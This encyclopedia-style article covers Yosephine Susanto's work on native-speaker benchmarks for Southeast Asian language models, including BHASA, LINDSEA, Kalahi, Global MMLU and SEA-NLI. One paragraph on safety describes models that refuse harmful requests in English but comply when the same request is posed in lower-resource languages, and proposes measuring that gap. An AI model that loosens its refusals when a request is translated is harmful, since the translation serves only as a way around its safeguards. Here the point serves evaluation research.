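# Yosephine Susanto and culturally grounded evaluation of Southeast Asian language models

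## Who Yosephine Susanto is, and the argument against relying on translated tests

Yosephine Susanto is a linguist who studies how well language models handle the languages of Southeast Asia. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, translate, summarise and hold a conversation, as ChatGPT does. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule. Most well-known benchmarks began in English, and the cheapest way to make a Thai or Indonesian version is to use translation software. Susanto and her co-authors argue that translated tests are a poor guide to a model's skill or safety in those languages, and that native speakers should write the material or at least check it.

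### Career and roles

Susanto works at AI Singapore, a national artificial intelligence programme based at the National University of Singapore. She earned her doctorate in linguistics at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University under Ng Bee Chin and Erik Cambria. The university's biographical page, *Yosephine Susanto*, lists emotion and sentiment analysis as the main subject of her research there. Sentiment analysis automatically sorts text by whether it expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion.

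Susanto's work in those years included a scheme for classifying emotions, set out in *The Hourglass Model Revisited* (Susanto, Livingstone and colleagues, 2020). The scheme places a word on four scales: joy to sadness, calmness to anger, pleasantness to disgust, and eagerness to fear. Its overall polarity, between −1 and +1, is the sum of its four values divided by the number of scales on which it has a value. A word like "death", which registers only as grief, therefore keeps its full negative weight. The older version of the scheme divided by a constant, which weakened it. On a set of product reviews, the new scheme classified 94.72% of sentences correctly, compared with 88.27% for the older version. As a next step, Susanto and her co-authors planned to develop a way to adjust the scheme to different cultures.

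A later study is entirely about culture, and its abstract appears under Susanto's name alone on the university's page. More than 3,000 people, either Javanese speakers or monolingual Indonesian speakers, rated Indonesian emotion words for category, intensity and valence (positive, negative or neutral). The two groups mapped the words differently. The abstract ends with a caution against treating "Indonesian" as one homogeneous cultural group, which matters for anyone building a test of Indonesian culture.

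Susanto's first published work on language models was BHASA, the 2023 test suite that AI Singapore later renamed and expanded as SEA-HELM. According to an appendix to *BHASA* (Leong, Susanto and colleagues, 2023), Wei Qi Leong led the project and Jian Gang Ngui led the parts on grammar and culture. Susanto managed and designed those parts in close collaboration with Ngui, analysed their results, and helped to analyse the Indonesian results for translation and summarising. She was also lead and corresponding author of *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025), the ten-author paper that presents the successor suite and its public leaderboard.

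She also helps build models, though her part in this is less visible. She co-authored *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI Singapore's own language models, and is one of 41 contributors listed alphabetically, without individual roles, in the report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (Adila, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of Susanto's published views on testing also appear in papers with several authors, so the argument against translated tests is best read as a group's argument.

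### AI Singapore, SEA-LION and the shortage of data

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is AI Singapore's family of openly released language models for the region. In his *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan, a senior minister of state in Singapore's government, said work began in 2023. SEA-LION is one of two national language models under a S$70 million programme, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched with AI Singapore and the public research agency A*STAR. Tan acknowledged that it is not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards. Noor and Kanitroj (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, say it appeared in December 2023 and include it among several models that put regional languages first.

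The team builds some of its models on existing ones. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the technical description of one recent version, reports further training in English and Southeast Asian languages on top of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's National Research Foundation, a government funder, pays for SEA-LION and also supported BHASA and SEA-HELM. The same organisation, with the same public funder, therefore makes both a family of models and the benchmarks used to rank them against their competitors.

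The stated reason for this is a shortage of data. "The region is not well represented in the digital space," Leslie Teo, who leads SEA-LION, told Fortune (2024). Southeast Asia has nearly 700 million people, almost a tenth of the world's population, and more than 1,000 languages, about a seventh of the world's total. Susanto and colleagues, who gave these figures, wrote that major models did not support most of those languages, citing the 2023 releases of Mistral and Claude. They blame scarce data and uneven internet access. Some languages are also harder to support because of their script. A tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model processes, has more trouble with non-Latin writing when it has little of it to learn from.

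Even the better-served languages have only moderate digital resources. Leong and colleagues use a published scale that runs from 0, for languages with virtually no digital material, to 5, for languages like English. Vietnamese gets a 4, and Indonesian, Thai and Tamil get a 3. (Tamil comes from South Asia, but it is an official language of Singapore and has speakers in Malaysia.) BHASA covers those four partly because they had enough data for testing. Khmer and Lao data is so scarce that models have little to learn from and researchers have little to test them on, so weaknesses in those languages can easily go unmeasured.

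### Testing before BHASA

Leong and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found only a handful of studies that included Southeast Asian languages. One of the first tested ChatGPT on Indonesian sentiment analysis and on translation between English and Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. It used 30 to 200 items per task, and human judges marked each translation as either right or wrong.

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported strong results for the model on machine translations of MMLU into other languages, including Indonesian and Thai. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam written in English that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Leong and colleagues objected that OpenAI had left out essential details of the procedure. They also thought it unclear whether GPT-4 would do as well on questions that had not been machine-translated.

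Several teams machine-translated their prompts, the instructions that tell a model what to do with each question. One study tested ChatGPT with both English and machine-translated prompts on tasks in Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil. MEGA, a broader multilingual comparison, found that machine-translated prompts often contained errors, which lowered scores. It recommended that native speakers check the translations. Leong and colleagues followed this advice and had native speakers translate every prompt by hand.

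Some test material did not depend on translation. M3Exam, for instance, contains 12,317 multiple-choice questions from exam papers in nine languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese. The BHASA paper criticizes M3Exam for resembling MMLU and not singling out any aspect of understanding or producing language.

English, Chinese and Japanese each had a collection of minimal pairs for testing grammar. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable, so each pair tests one rule. Leong and colleagues knew of no such collection for a Southeast Asian language, and of no study of cultural knowledge aimed at the region's languages. The nearest thing to such a study was GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions on global issues from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's own model tended to answer like people in the United States and in some European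 and South American countries.

### Four claims

The case against relying on translated tests is spread over several papers and consists of four claims that need different evidence.

One argument against relying on translated tests is that translated text differs from text written natively in the same language. Linguists call the traits that set it apart translationese, and both the BHASA and the SEA-HELM papers cite a line of research on it that goes back to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Even a translation without mistakes can have translationese, since its word choice and sentence structure may follow the original. People who use a model in Thai mostly write ordinary Thai, so a score on translated Thai may not predict how well the model will serve them. This argument depends on two empirical claims, that the texts differ and that the difference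 affects scores, and someone could accept the first but doubt the second. The best evidence against the second would be models getting the same scores, in the same order, on native and translated questions matched for subject and difficulty. Such a comparison is hard to arrange because native and translated datasets usually differ in subject matter as well.

Translation also adds errors, in the questions or in the prompts. BHASA's translators found several places where a translation program could go wrong without anyone noticing. One task asks whether one sentence follows from another, and its technical terms ("premise", "entailment") had no good equivalents in the target languages, so the team used everyday wording such as "If X is true, Y must be true". Indonesian has two words for "summary": *ringkasan* is any shortened text, while *rangkuman* is one shortened systematically to keep the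 essence. In Tamil, the verb form depends on how respectfully the user addresses the model. Whether such choices matter is again an empirical question, but an easier one to answer, because native speakers can count and correct the errors in a translated test and researchers can then rerun the models. If there were few errors, or if correcting them barely changed the scores, the claim would be much weaker. The answer may also change over time, since the error rate of translation software in 2023 is weak evidence about software in 2026.

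A question about American law is still about American law after a flawless translation into Vietnamese. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025), including Susanto, make this point most fully in *Global MMLU*. They write that translation carries over the cultural and regional assumptions of the original questions, which often test knowledge irrelevant to the new audience. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* makes the same complaint about global metrics in general. Susanto and colleagues go further and warn of cultural erasure, in which stereotyped or uniform views crowd out local ones.

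This claim about culture is only partly empirical. Annotators can count how many questions depend on knowledge of a particular country, and researchers can check whether the ranking of models changes when those questions are removed. A small count or a stable ranking would be evidence against the claim. But no experiment will settle whether a benchmark for Indonesian should include questions about Indonesia, because that depends on what the benchmark is for. Someone who only wants to know whether a model can do physics in Indonesian has less reason to include them.

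The remaining claim is about safety. Developers do much of their safety testing in English, and a model that declines a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. Susanto and colleagues cite two 2024 studies for the view that inputs in lower-resource languages can make unsafe responses more likely. One could test this by giving a model the same harmful requests in English and in, say, Filipino, and comparing how often it complies. Equal rates across many models and languages would count against the claim. Leong and colleagues also note that what provokes toxic speech can differ between Western and Eastern settings, so an English list of harms may leave out remarks that people in Jakarta or Bangkok would find abusive. This is harder to test in the same way, because somebody has to ask people there what they consider harmful, and they may disagree with one another.

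The safety comparison just described requires translation because it uses the same requests in two languages. A gap in safety between English and Filipino is therefore a reason to test in Filipino, but it doesn't by itself show that the test material must be native. The argument for native material has to rest on translationese, translation errors or cultural content. If all three turned out to have small effects, a carefully translated safety test would be enough.

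### Native speakers at every stage

As a remedy, Susanto and colleagues propose involving native speakers at each stage of planning and building a dataset. They prefer data originally written in the target language. Where none exists, native speakers translate and adapt English material, and they also write the prompts in the target language. The approach belongs to a wider movement for participatory AI, in which the people a system affects help design it.

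This position is much less strict than a ban on translation. BHASA's stated standard was data "sourced natively or at least professionally translated", and both suites contain translated datasets. The group rejects machine-translated or model-generated text produced with little input from the community. If a team machine-translated a benchmark and then paid native speakers to check every line, the group would therefore disagree with it on fairly narrow grounds, mostly translationese and the choice of content, which line-by-line checking does not fix.

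The remedy takes money and time, and how well it works depends on who the native speakers are. For SEA-HELM, the team recruited paid translators and annotators through public advertisements, and most were students at local universities or members of the public. A native Indonesian speaker can judge whether an Indonesian sentence sounds natural, but may not be able to say what Indonesians in general find polite, funny or offensive, since Susanto's own study found differences between speakers of Javanese and monolingual speakers of Indonesian.

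## BHASA and LINDSEA, 2023: tests of language tasks, grammar and culture

AI Singapore's team released BHASA in September 2023 as a first attempt to build a test suite with native speakers. Its name plays on the Sanskrit word for "language". The suite has three parts: eight language tasks in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil; LINDSEA, a set of handmade tests of grammar and meaning in Indonesian and Tamil; and a small set of questions about Indonesian and Tamil culture. Leong and colleagues ran the full suite on OpenAI's GPT-4, and all but the cultural questions on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both were March 2023 versions, so the scores are out of date.

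### Eight language tasks

Four of the tasks test understanding: picking out names of people, places and organisations, finding the answer to a question in a passage, judging sentiment, and spotting abusive language. Two require the model to produce text, by translating to and from English and summarising news articles. In the two reasoning tasks, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and chooses the likelier cause or effect of an event. The team included a task if it could find a decent dataset for at least three of the four languages, and it found none for abusive language in Tamil.

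Scores were generally highest in Indonesian, followed by Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil. The cause-and-effect task allows one of the cleaner comparisons because its questions are translations of the same English set. With English prompts, GPT-4 got 96.8% right in Indonesian, 94.0% in Vietnamese, 91.0% in Thai and 78.0% in Tamil. On the task about whether one sentence follows from another, its score dropped from 85.5% in Indonesian to about 50% in Tamil, but the datasets differ. Indonesians wrote the Indonesian items, professionals translated the Vietnamese and Thai ones, and the Tamil set was machine-translated, despite the team's own standard. Some of the gap may come from the data rather than GPT-4's Tamil.

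The team ran every task with prompts in both English and the language being tested. Native prompts sometimes helped. GPT-4's score for detecting abusive language rose from 57.5 to 64.0 in Indonesian and from 61.5 to 70.7 in Thai, though it barely changed in Vietnamese. Leong and colleagues suggest that a native prompt may steer the model away from an English speaker's reading of the text. One of their examples is a Vietnamese student's comment that the teacher's exercises should be closer to the exam. GPT-4 classified the comment as neutral when prompted in English, but as negative when prompted in Vietnamese, because the student was implying dissatisfaction.

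In other cases native prompts lowered scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the Tamil cause-and-effect questions fell from 56.8% to 1.6%, because it gave no answer to most of them. A low score with a native prompt can therefore mean that the model misunderstood the instructions, regardless of how well it can identify causes and effects.

### Errors and memorised answers in the test data

Terms such as "entailment" had caused trouble in the prompts, but the datasets had worse problems. The cause-and-effect questions come from XCOPA, a professionally translated dataset with 500 test questions in each of 11 languages. Half should ask for a cause and half for an effect, but in Thai all 500 asked for an effect. One item gives the situation "The office was closed" and treats "It was a holiday" as its effect. Indonesian, Italian, Swedish and Turkish had the same fault to a lesser degree. Leong and colleagues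 corrected the labels in the languages they used. They knew of no earlier study that had reported the problem, so it is unclear whether published XCOPA scores come from the faulty version.

Someone who knew no Thai could have found the wrong labels by counting, since they are not translation errors. But some of the Indonesian items also had mistakes that only a reader of Indonesian would notice. For instance, "The family searched the neighborhood" was translated as a sentence about a family looking for its neighbours.

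Professional translators had also produced FLORES, the dataset for the translation task. One Indonesian sentence mistranslated a warning to people living near a nuclear plant as a warning about vegetation. Three native speakers judged a sample of 20 translations from English into Indonesian and accepted, on average, 6 of the professional translations and 10 of GPT-4's. The judges were lay people who often disagreed with one another, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, a model can lose marks for differing from a reference translation that is wrong.

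Data written natively also had errors. A question-answering set written in Tamil gave 1945 as the founding year of India's national committee for space research. The committee dates from 1962, and the accompanying passage did not mention 1945. This supports having native speakers check test material more than it supports having them write it.

The team also found signs that GPT-4 had been trained on some of the test data. It took 20 Tamil sentences from FLORES and compared GPT-4's English translations with the reference English. Eight matched exactly, although the Tamil often differed from the English. In one reference, a tiger can climb "(though not well)", and GPT-4's translation included that phrase even though the Tamil did not. The evidence is indirect because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, but such matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

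Something similar happened with summaries of news articles written in Indonesian. GPT-4's summary of a story about a boy who found a flaw in Instagram gave his age and the size of his reward, which were in the reference summary but not in the article. Writing a test in the original language instead of translating it therefore doesn't protect it once it is online and a company trains on it.

### Questions about culture

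For the cultural part, the team wrote questions on language, literature, history and customs that they expected people from each culture to find easy. They tested only GPT-4, with prompts in Indonesian or Tamil. It had to explain proverbs, recommend folk tales, identify historical figures, and describe customs and traditional games. Follow-up questions tested whether it could apply this information, for instance by writing a story to illustrate a proverb. Co-authors who were native speakers marked the answers from 0 to 2.

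GPT-4 scored 23.5% on Indonesian culture and 30.9% on Tamil culture. It got half marks for proverbs in both languages and none for traditional games. It described *Patok Lele*, an Indonesian game played with two sticks, as a restaurant, and defined kabaddi, a popular Indian sport, as betraying or cheating someone. It linked *kolam*, the Tamil custom of drawing patterns with rice flour, to terrorism.

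The totals depend heavily on how the team weighted the questions. Of the 34 marks for Indonesian culture, 12 were for writing *pantun*, a form of verse with an ABAB rhyme scheme whose opening lines may have nothing to do with its message. GPT-4 got none of them. Leaving those marks out raises its Indonesian score to about 36%, above its Tamil score. Leong and colleagues also didn't give scores for Indonesian or Tamil people answering the same questions. This matters most for the Indonesian customs, which came from ten regions, because somebody from Java might not recognise a custom from Sumba.

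A separate pilot study of cultural sensitivity used six questions on gender and social norms. Three Indonesian and three Singaporean Tamil volunteers, all acquaintances of the co-authors, rated GPT-4's answers from 1 to 5 for naturalness, helpfulness and social appropriateness. In one prompt, an Indonesian woman asked how to become a man completely. GPT-4 described counselling, hormone therapy and possibly surgery. The volunteers rated this answer 3.67 for helpfulness and 2.00 for appropriateness, and in their own answers they stressed that such a step has severe social consequences in Indonesia.

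The team defined appropriateness as agreement with social or cultural norms, so a model could score well either by warning the person asking about likely hostility or by siding with the majority against them. The warning could be useful to that person, whatever one thinks of the hostility. The Tamil results also show how hard it is to identify a norm. An answer to a couple who wanted to live together before marriage scored only 2.33 for appropriateness, which the team attributed to its not mentioning social disapproval. Yet the volunteers' own replies were generally favourable to living together. The team presented the pilot as unrepresentative and called for a much larger study. For Kalahi, its 2024 test for Filipino, the team started from everyday situations instead.

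### How LINDSEA works

Results on the language tasks suggested which parts of grammar a model handled poorly, but could not confirm this. LINDSEA tests one feature of the language at a time. It covers syntax (the rules for building sentences), semantics (what words and sentences mean) and pragmatics (what people can infer beyond the literal words).

It uses four formats:

- **Minimal pairs.** The model picks the more acceptable sentence in each pair.
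- **Translation.** The model puts a sentence into English, and linguists mark from 0 to 2 how well it has kept the meaning.
- **Information recovery.** The model answers an open question, such as whom a pronoun refers to.
- **Binary choice.** The model fills a gap with one of two names, or judges a statement true or false.

The linguists drew up a list of categories from reference grammars and research papers, then wrote the sentences by hand with native speakers, usually ten per category. BLiMP, the best-known English collection of minimal pairs, instead generates its sentences from templates, and some sound odd. The first release of LINDSEA had 380 minimal pairs in Indonesian and 200 in Tamil.

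Three native speakers of each language then rated about a fifth of the pairs. In the first round they could mark both sentences in a pair as grammatical, or neither, and the linguists used their comments to rewrite the weak pairs. In the second round they had to choose one sentence. For Indonesian, all three raters agreed on 75 of 78 pairs, after the team dropped two categories. This is good evidence that the remaining pairs have clear answers, although the discussion and the forced choice will have raised agreement. The 100% agreement for Tamil is weaker evidence, because the team released only the categories on which the raters had agreed completely.

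Raters had to judge Indonesian pairs such as *Tono membuatkan Tini kue* ("Tono makes Tini a cake") and *Tono membuatkan kue Tini*. Without the word *untuk* ("for"), the recipient has to come before the cake, so the second sentence is unacceptable with that meaning. Strictly speaking, it could mean that Tono is making a cake called Tini. Because of objections like this, the team asked raters in the second round to choose the more plausible sentence. GPT-4 got all ten pairs on word order in this construction right, but English uses the same order in "makes Tini a cake", so success here may not require much knowledge of Indonesian.

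Idioms are harder to test with a pair, so LINDSEA uses translation. The Tamil sentence *Ravi kālam ānār*, literally "Ravi became time", means that Ravi passed away. GPT-4 translated it as "Ravi became a pen". Leong and colleagues point out that a similar word, with a short first vowel, means "pen" in Hindi and several related languages, and suggest that those languages may have influenced the translation. GPT-4 earned 6 of 20 marks on Tamil idioms overall.

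Some of the pragmatic questions are unlikely to have come from an English test. "Budi killed Ali, but he did not die" is a contradiction in English but makes sense in Indonesian, because the Indonesian verb does not have to mean that the killing succeeded. On 20 true-or-false questions about such verbs, GPT-4 got 13 right with English prompts and 10 with Indonesian prompts, the score expected from guessing.

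### The 2023 scores and the preference for B

GPT-4's scores, in per cent, were as follows:

| Language and prompts | Syntax | Semantics | Pragmatics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian, English prompts | 64.67 | 66.36 | 70.77 | 67.27 |
| Indonesian, native prompts | 61.34 | 71.60 | 82.45 | 71.80 |
| Tamil, English prompts | 52.14 | 33.43 | 59.26 | 48.28 |
| Tamil, native prompts | 48.21 | 33.42 | 55.16 | 45.60 |

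GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse, with 44.66 in Indonesian and 29.46 in Tamil when prompted in English.

These figures reflect a scoring rule meant to limit position bias, a model's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list. In an early run on the minimal pairs, GPT-4 chose B twice as often as A. The team therefore gave it every pair three times, in default, reversed and random order, and counted an answer as correct only if GPT-4 was right all three times. They applied the same rule to the questions that asked it to fill a gap with one of two names.

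Without the rule, GPT-4 would have looked either excellent or terrible at Tamil. With Tamil prompts, it scored 97.5% when the correct answer was always B and 34% when it was always A. It got 62 of the 200 pairs (31%) right in all three runs, which is roughly how often its grasp of the grammar outweighed its preference for B.

The rule also changes what a low score means. A model that always answers B scores 0, however much grammar it might reveal in some other test. One that tosses a coin every time gets ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. (Two sentences have only two possible orders, so the third run repeats one of the others. A model that guesses but sticks to its guess for each order would get about 25%.)

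Leong and colleagues took a score of 10% or less in a category to mean that the model consistently got the rule wrong, but such a score can also come from inconsistent answers, which earn nothing. They also described GPT-4 as far below chance on the Tamil gap-filling questions, although its score of 9 out of 58 (15.5%) was slightly better than random guessing. Of the 49 questions it missed, it was consistently wrong on only 7 and inconsistent on 42.

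The true-or-false questions on pragmatics had no such rule, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4's 59.26 for Tamil pragmatics is only a little better than that, while its 52.14 for syntax, though lower, is far above the score expected from guessing. The overall score averages the two without adjusting for this difference.

Averaging also inflates GPT-4's score for Indonesian syntax. The score weights four groups of rules equally, and GPT-4 got every pair right in the smallest group, which has only 20. Counting every pair equally, it got 206 of 380 right, or 54%.

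Each category has only about ten sentences, so a single answer moves its score by about ten points, and explaining individual failures is risky. Leong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 relied on English grammar and therefore failed on features that English lacks, such as the Indonesian possessive ending *-nya*, where it scored 0 out of 10. Their results only partly support this explanation. GPT-4 scored 9 out of 10 on doubled adjectives, which are not a regular feature of English, and 5 out of 10 on leaving out a repeated verb phrase, which is common in English.

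Both models also came from OpenAI, which did not release the probabilities they assigned to sentences. Older studies with minimal pairs compared those probabilities instead of prompting the model. The team considered that method more accurate and used prompts only because it had no alternative. Prompts test whether a model can report a judgement about grammar, which it may fail to do even for rules it follows in its own writing.

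### From choosing sentences to writing them

LINDSEA became the linguistics section of SEA-HELM, where Susanto and colleagues list only its syntax and pragmatics tests, still in Indonesian and Tamil. A program can mark these tests, whereas the translations and open questions from 2023 needed human markers.

In 2026 AI Singapore added a version in which models have to write sentences that show a given linguistic feature. This removes position bias, because there is no A or B to choose from, and it requires models to apply a rule instead of spotting violations. Marking is harder, because a judge has to decide whether each sentence is acceptable and whether it shows the feature. A model could also pass by repeating an example from a grammar book.

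## Testing cultural knowledge, from Kalahi in 2024 to SEA-NLI in 2026

After BHASA, which included a small set of cultural questions, Susanto and her co-authors worked on three larger tests that involve culture. Filipino speakers wrote Kalahi (2024) by hand. Global MMLU is a translated English exam whose questions are sorted by whether they depend on cultural knowledge. For SEA-NLI (2026), a language model drafted the questions and native speakers checked them.

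### Top-down and bottom-up tests

A top-down cultural test takes its topics and correct answers from sources such as international values surveys, government websites or academic papers, while a bottom-up test starts from what community members say they think or would do. In *KALAHI*, Montalan, Ngui and colleagues (2024) found that most cultural tests used only the top-down approach. An earlier Filipino test, PH-Eval, drew on official and academic documents and was written in English.

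They base their argument on a definition of culture as something people express through their choices and actions. If that is right, a list of topics drawn up without the community will miss much of what matters. They still consider both approaches necessary, but concentrated on bottom-up work because there was less of it. This seems reasonable, since a survey of thousands of people better shows how common a view is, while a conversation can bring up situations that survey designers didn't think to ask about.

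### Writing Kalahi

The team began with the most popular Google searches in the Philippines from 2018 to 2023. These were mostly for topics such as COVID news, English–Filipino translation and song lyrics, which covered too little of daily life. Four native speakers therefore used them only as a starting point for brainstorming with three linguists and research experts. The native speakers then wrote 84 prompts, with several good and bad responses to each.

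Next, 17 people in three focus groups criticised the drafts. One group was a middle-income family of five, and the others were working professionals with lower to middle or upper incomes. Their main objection was that the best response often depended on who was asking. The team added details such as "I am not rich" or "I am close to the people there", which turned the 84 prompts into 150. The most common topics are social etiquette, work, local know-how, and food and gatherings.

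In one prompt, a nine-year-old at a family reunion asks what to do now that their grandmother has extended her hand. The best response is to take her hand gently and place it against one's forehead, a gesture of respect called *mano*. Shaking her hand is one of the responses the team calls "irrelevant", meaning unhelpful or harmful in the user's cultural situation. These responses are meant to sound reasonable to an outsider, so general good sense shouldn't be enough to rule them out.

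Three other native speakers then tested the finished set by choosing what an average Filipino would do. At least two of them picked the intended response on 142 of the 150 prompts. In one exception, other mourners at a wake invite a guest to gamble. The intended response is to join in, because gambling keeps the mourners awake and part of the winnings goes to the bereaved family. Two of the three speakers chose something else, which the team attributed to the two speakers' personal views on gambling.

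### What the scores measure

Kalahi has two main scores, both based on how likely a model is to continue a prompt with each prewritten response, adjusted for length. For MC1, the model gets a point if the best response is more probable than every irrelevant one. MC2 is the share of the responses' total probability that goes to the acceptable ones, including the best one.

The three validators averaged 89.1% on MC1. SeaLLMs 3, the best of the nine small models the team tested, scored 46.0%, and chance was 24.3%. AI Singapore's own SEA-LION 2.1 came sixth with 40.0%.

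The gap between people and models is large, but their tasks differed. The validators saw the options side by side and predicted which one an average Filipino would choose. The models were given only the user's question, and their score depended on the probability they assigned to a particular wording. A model might have learned about *mano* and still lose the point because the sentence describing it is unusual.

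Montalan and colleagues also concluded that models advertised as supporting Filipino did better, but this depends on including BLOOMZ and Falcon, two older models that scored close to chance. The four models advertised as supporting Filipino average 40.7% on MC1, against 35.3% for the other five. Without BLOOMZ and Falcon, the other three average 41.6%.

MC2 is even less informative. All nine models scored between 0.501 and 0.507, and the team thought the differences between acceptable and irrelevant responses might be insignificant. The length adjustment may be partly responsible, because it can bring the score close to 0.5 even when a model clearly prefers the acceptable response. For example, if an acceptable response has an average log-probability of −0.50 per character and an irrelevant one −0.52, comparing the adjusted probabilities gives an MC2 of about 0.505. Yet if both responses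 are 80 characters long, the model is about five times as likely to produce the acceptable one.

In the most useful check, six native speakers, in two groups of three, rated the answers that four models wrote to 60 of the prompts. One criterion was whether the advice was "actionable", meaning that someone could follow it within the culture's morals, restrictions and preferences.

| Model | Advertised as supporting Filipino | MC1 | Answers rated actionable |
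|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | Yes | 46.0% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 44.0% | 57% |
| Qwen 2 7B | Yes | 43.3% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 40.7% | 75% |

Gemma 2 had the lowest MC1 score of the four and by far the most usable answers. The raters also found 93% of its answers free of factual errors, compared with 52% for SeaLLMs 3. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results cast doubt on MC1 as a measure of how well a model would serve a Filipino user. Montalan and colleagues advise against relying on any single score and recommend having people check the answers.

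### Typical behaviour and good advice

In another prompt, a parent who is "not rich" has an eight-year-old with severe flu and asks what to do. Gemma 2 recommended rest, water and soft food, which the team considered culturally relevant. Llama 3.1 recommended taking the child to hospital and calling local health services. The team called this culturally irrelevant because many Filipino families cannot afford treatment, even in the public system, and would try home remedies first.

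An answer that ignores cost deserves a lower mark, because a parent who can't pay for a hospital needs to know what to do at home and where to find cheap care. But severe flu can be dangerous for a child, and avoiding doctors isn't safe just because many families do it. A better answer would combine home care with the warning signs that mean the child needs a doctor whatever the cost. By the team's definition, a relevant response must be both helpful and harmless, and advice that leaves out those signs may be neither.

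The same problem comes up when relatives invite a high school student to drink. The intended answer is that the student can try a little if a parent allows it and the relatives can look after the student. An average Filipino family may well do this, but a developer could still have good reasons not to want a model to give a teenager that advice.

Kalahi's prompts are requests for advice, so a company that trained a model to raise its Kalahi score might teach it to recommend whatever is common among Filipinos. This matters more for medicine or alcohol than for *mano*. Kalahi is still defensible as a test of whether a model knows how Filipinos behave, which is useful knowledge even for a model that recommends something else.

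All the focus-group participants lived in Metro Manila and had spent most of their lives there, and Montalan and colleagues limit their claims to the culture of that region. Someone from Mindanao might consider different behaviour typical.

In 2026 AI Singapore introduced a version of Kalahi without prewritten options. Models write their own answers, and another model grades them against criteria specific to each prompt. This avoids penalising differences in wording, but the results depend on how well the grading model can judge answers about Filipino culture. In 2024 the team considered grading with commercial models infeasible because of their Western bias. Models have improved a great deal since then, and written criteria should help, but checking whether the grading is reliable requires comparing it with the marks of Filipino raters.

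Kalahi's 2024 scores are also a poor guide to what later models can do. *FilBench* (2025) compared 27 models on Filipino tasks, and a 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION model scored 76.8 for cultural knowledge, about the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These are aggregate scores on a different scale, so they are not directly comparable with the 46.0%.

### Global MMLU and the case for translation

Kalahi can't show whether a model is better at Filipino or Vietnamese. Even if Vietnam had a similar test, its questions would be different and might be harder. Comparing languages is easier with parallel tests, which use the same questions in every language. In practice, these tests are translated. Global MMLU, for example, covers 42 languages, including the original English.

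To find out how much of the exam depended on culture, Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators examine 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For each question, at least three annotators marked whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. The team classified a question as "culturally sensitive" if at least half of its annotators marked the same requirement, and as "culturally agnostic" otherwise.

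The sensitive group contained 792 questions, or 28% of the sample. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the questions tied to a single culture, and North America and Europe together accounted for 84.9% of those tied to a single region. The share of sensitive questions ranged from about 3% in science and mathematics to 68% in the humanities. Every sampled question in the "moral scenarios" subject counted as sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the United States.

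The team then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample and on each group of questions. When only the agnostic questions were used, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank, by a combined 3.7 places. With only the sensitive questions, the average rose to 5.7 models and a combined 7.3 places. In Indonesian, no model moved more than two places in either case.

This is weaker evidence of cultural distortion than it looks. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall one. The sensitive group is smaller, which makes its ranking noisier. Over half of its questions come from the humanities, so a model could move up because it is good at philosophy. Singh and colleagues partly address this with a shorter version that has 200 questions of each kind, and report that rankings were still more volatile on the sensitive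 ones. A stronger check would compare sensitive and agnostic questions from the same subjects.

The translations vary in quality. For Indonesian, the team used professional translations released by OpenAI. Volunteers corrected some of the Google Translate output for Malay and Vietnamese, but the Filipino version is entirely machine-translated. Across the languages they reviewed, annotators edited 36.9% of the samples they saw, though many of those edits may have been stylistic.

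The team also compared human and machine translations of the sensitive questions in three languages. In French, models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine version. The team suggests this is because models learn such languages largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test could overstate how well a model handles the language people actually use. This supports part of the argument against relying on translated tests, but the comparison did not include text originally written in Yoruba.

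Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores on the two groups separately. Doing so shows how much a model's result depends on Western knowledge, but it doesn't add questions about Indonesia or the Philippines.

### SEA-NLI

SEA-NLI uses local content from Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, with every item in both English and a language of the country (Tamil for Singapore). Like BHASA, it tests natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

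*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall", followed by "Dan bought a bedding item". The second sentence contradicts the first because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. A model that had never heard of the variety could probably guess the contradiction from the words "fruit stall".

The team started with 7,904 Wikipedia topics in ten categories, including food, landmarks, clothing and politics, and annotators removed those unrelated to their country. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then drafted the sentence pairs, following rules meant to prevent giveaways, such as not forming a contradiction just by adding "not".

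Two programs filtered the drafts. One predicted the answer from the words in the English version, and the other was DeBERTa-v3, an older language model that the team assumed had little knowledge of Southeast Asia. If either got the answer right, GPT-5.2 rewrote the item. Only about 2% of the drafts passed in the first round, and the team stopped after four rounds. The final set of 2,160 items has 1,443 "normal" ones that passed at once and 717 "hard" ones that needed rewriting.

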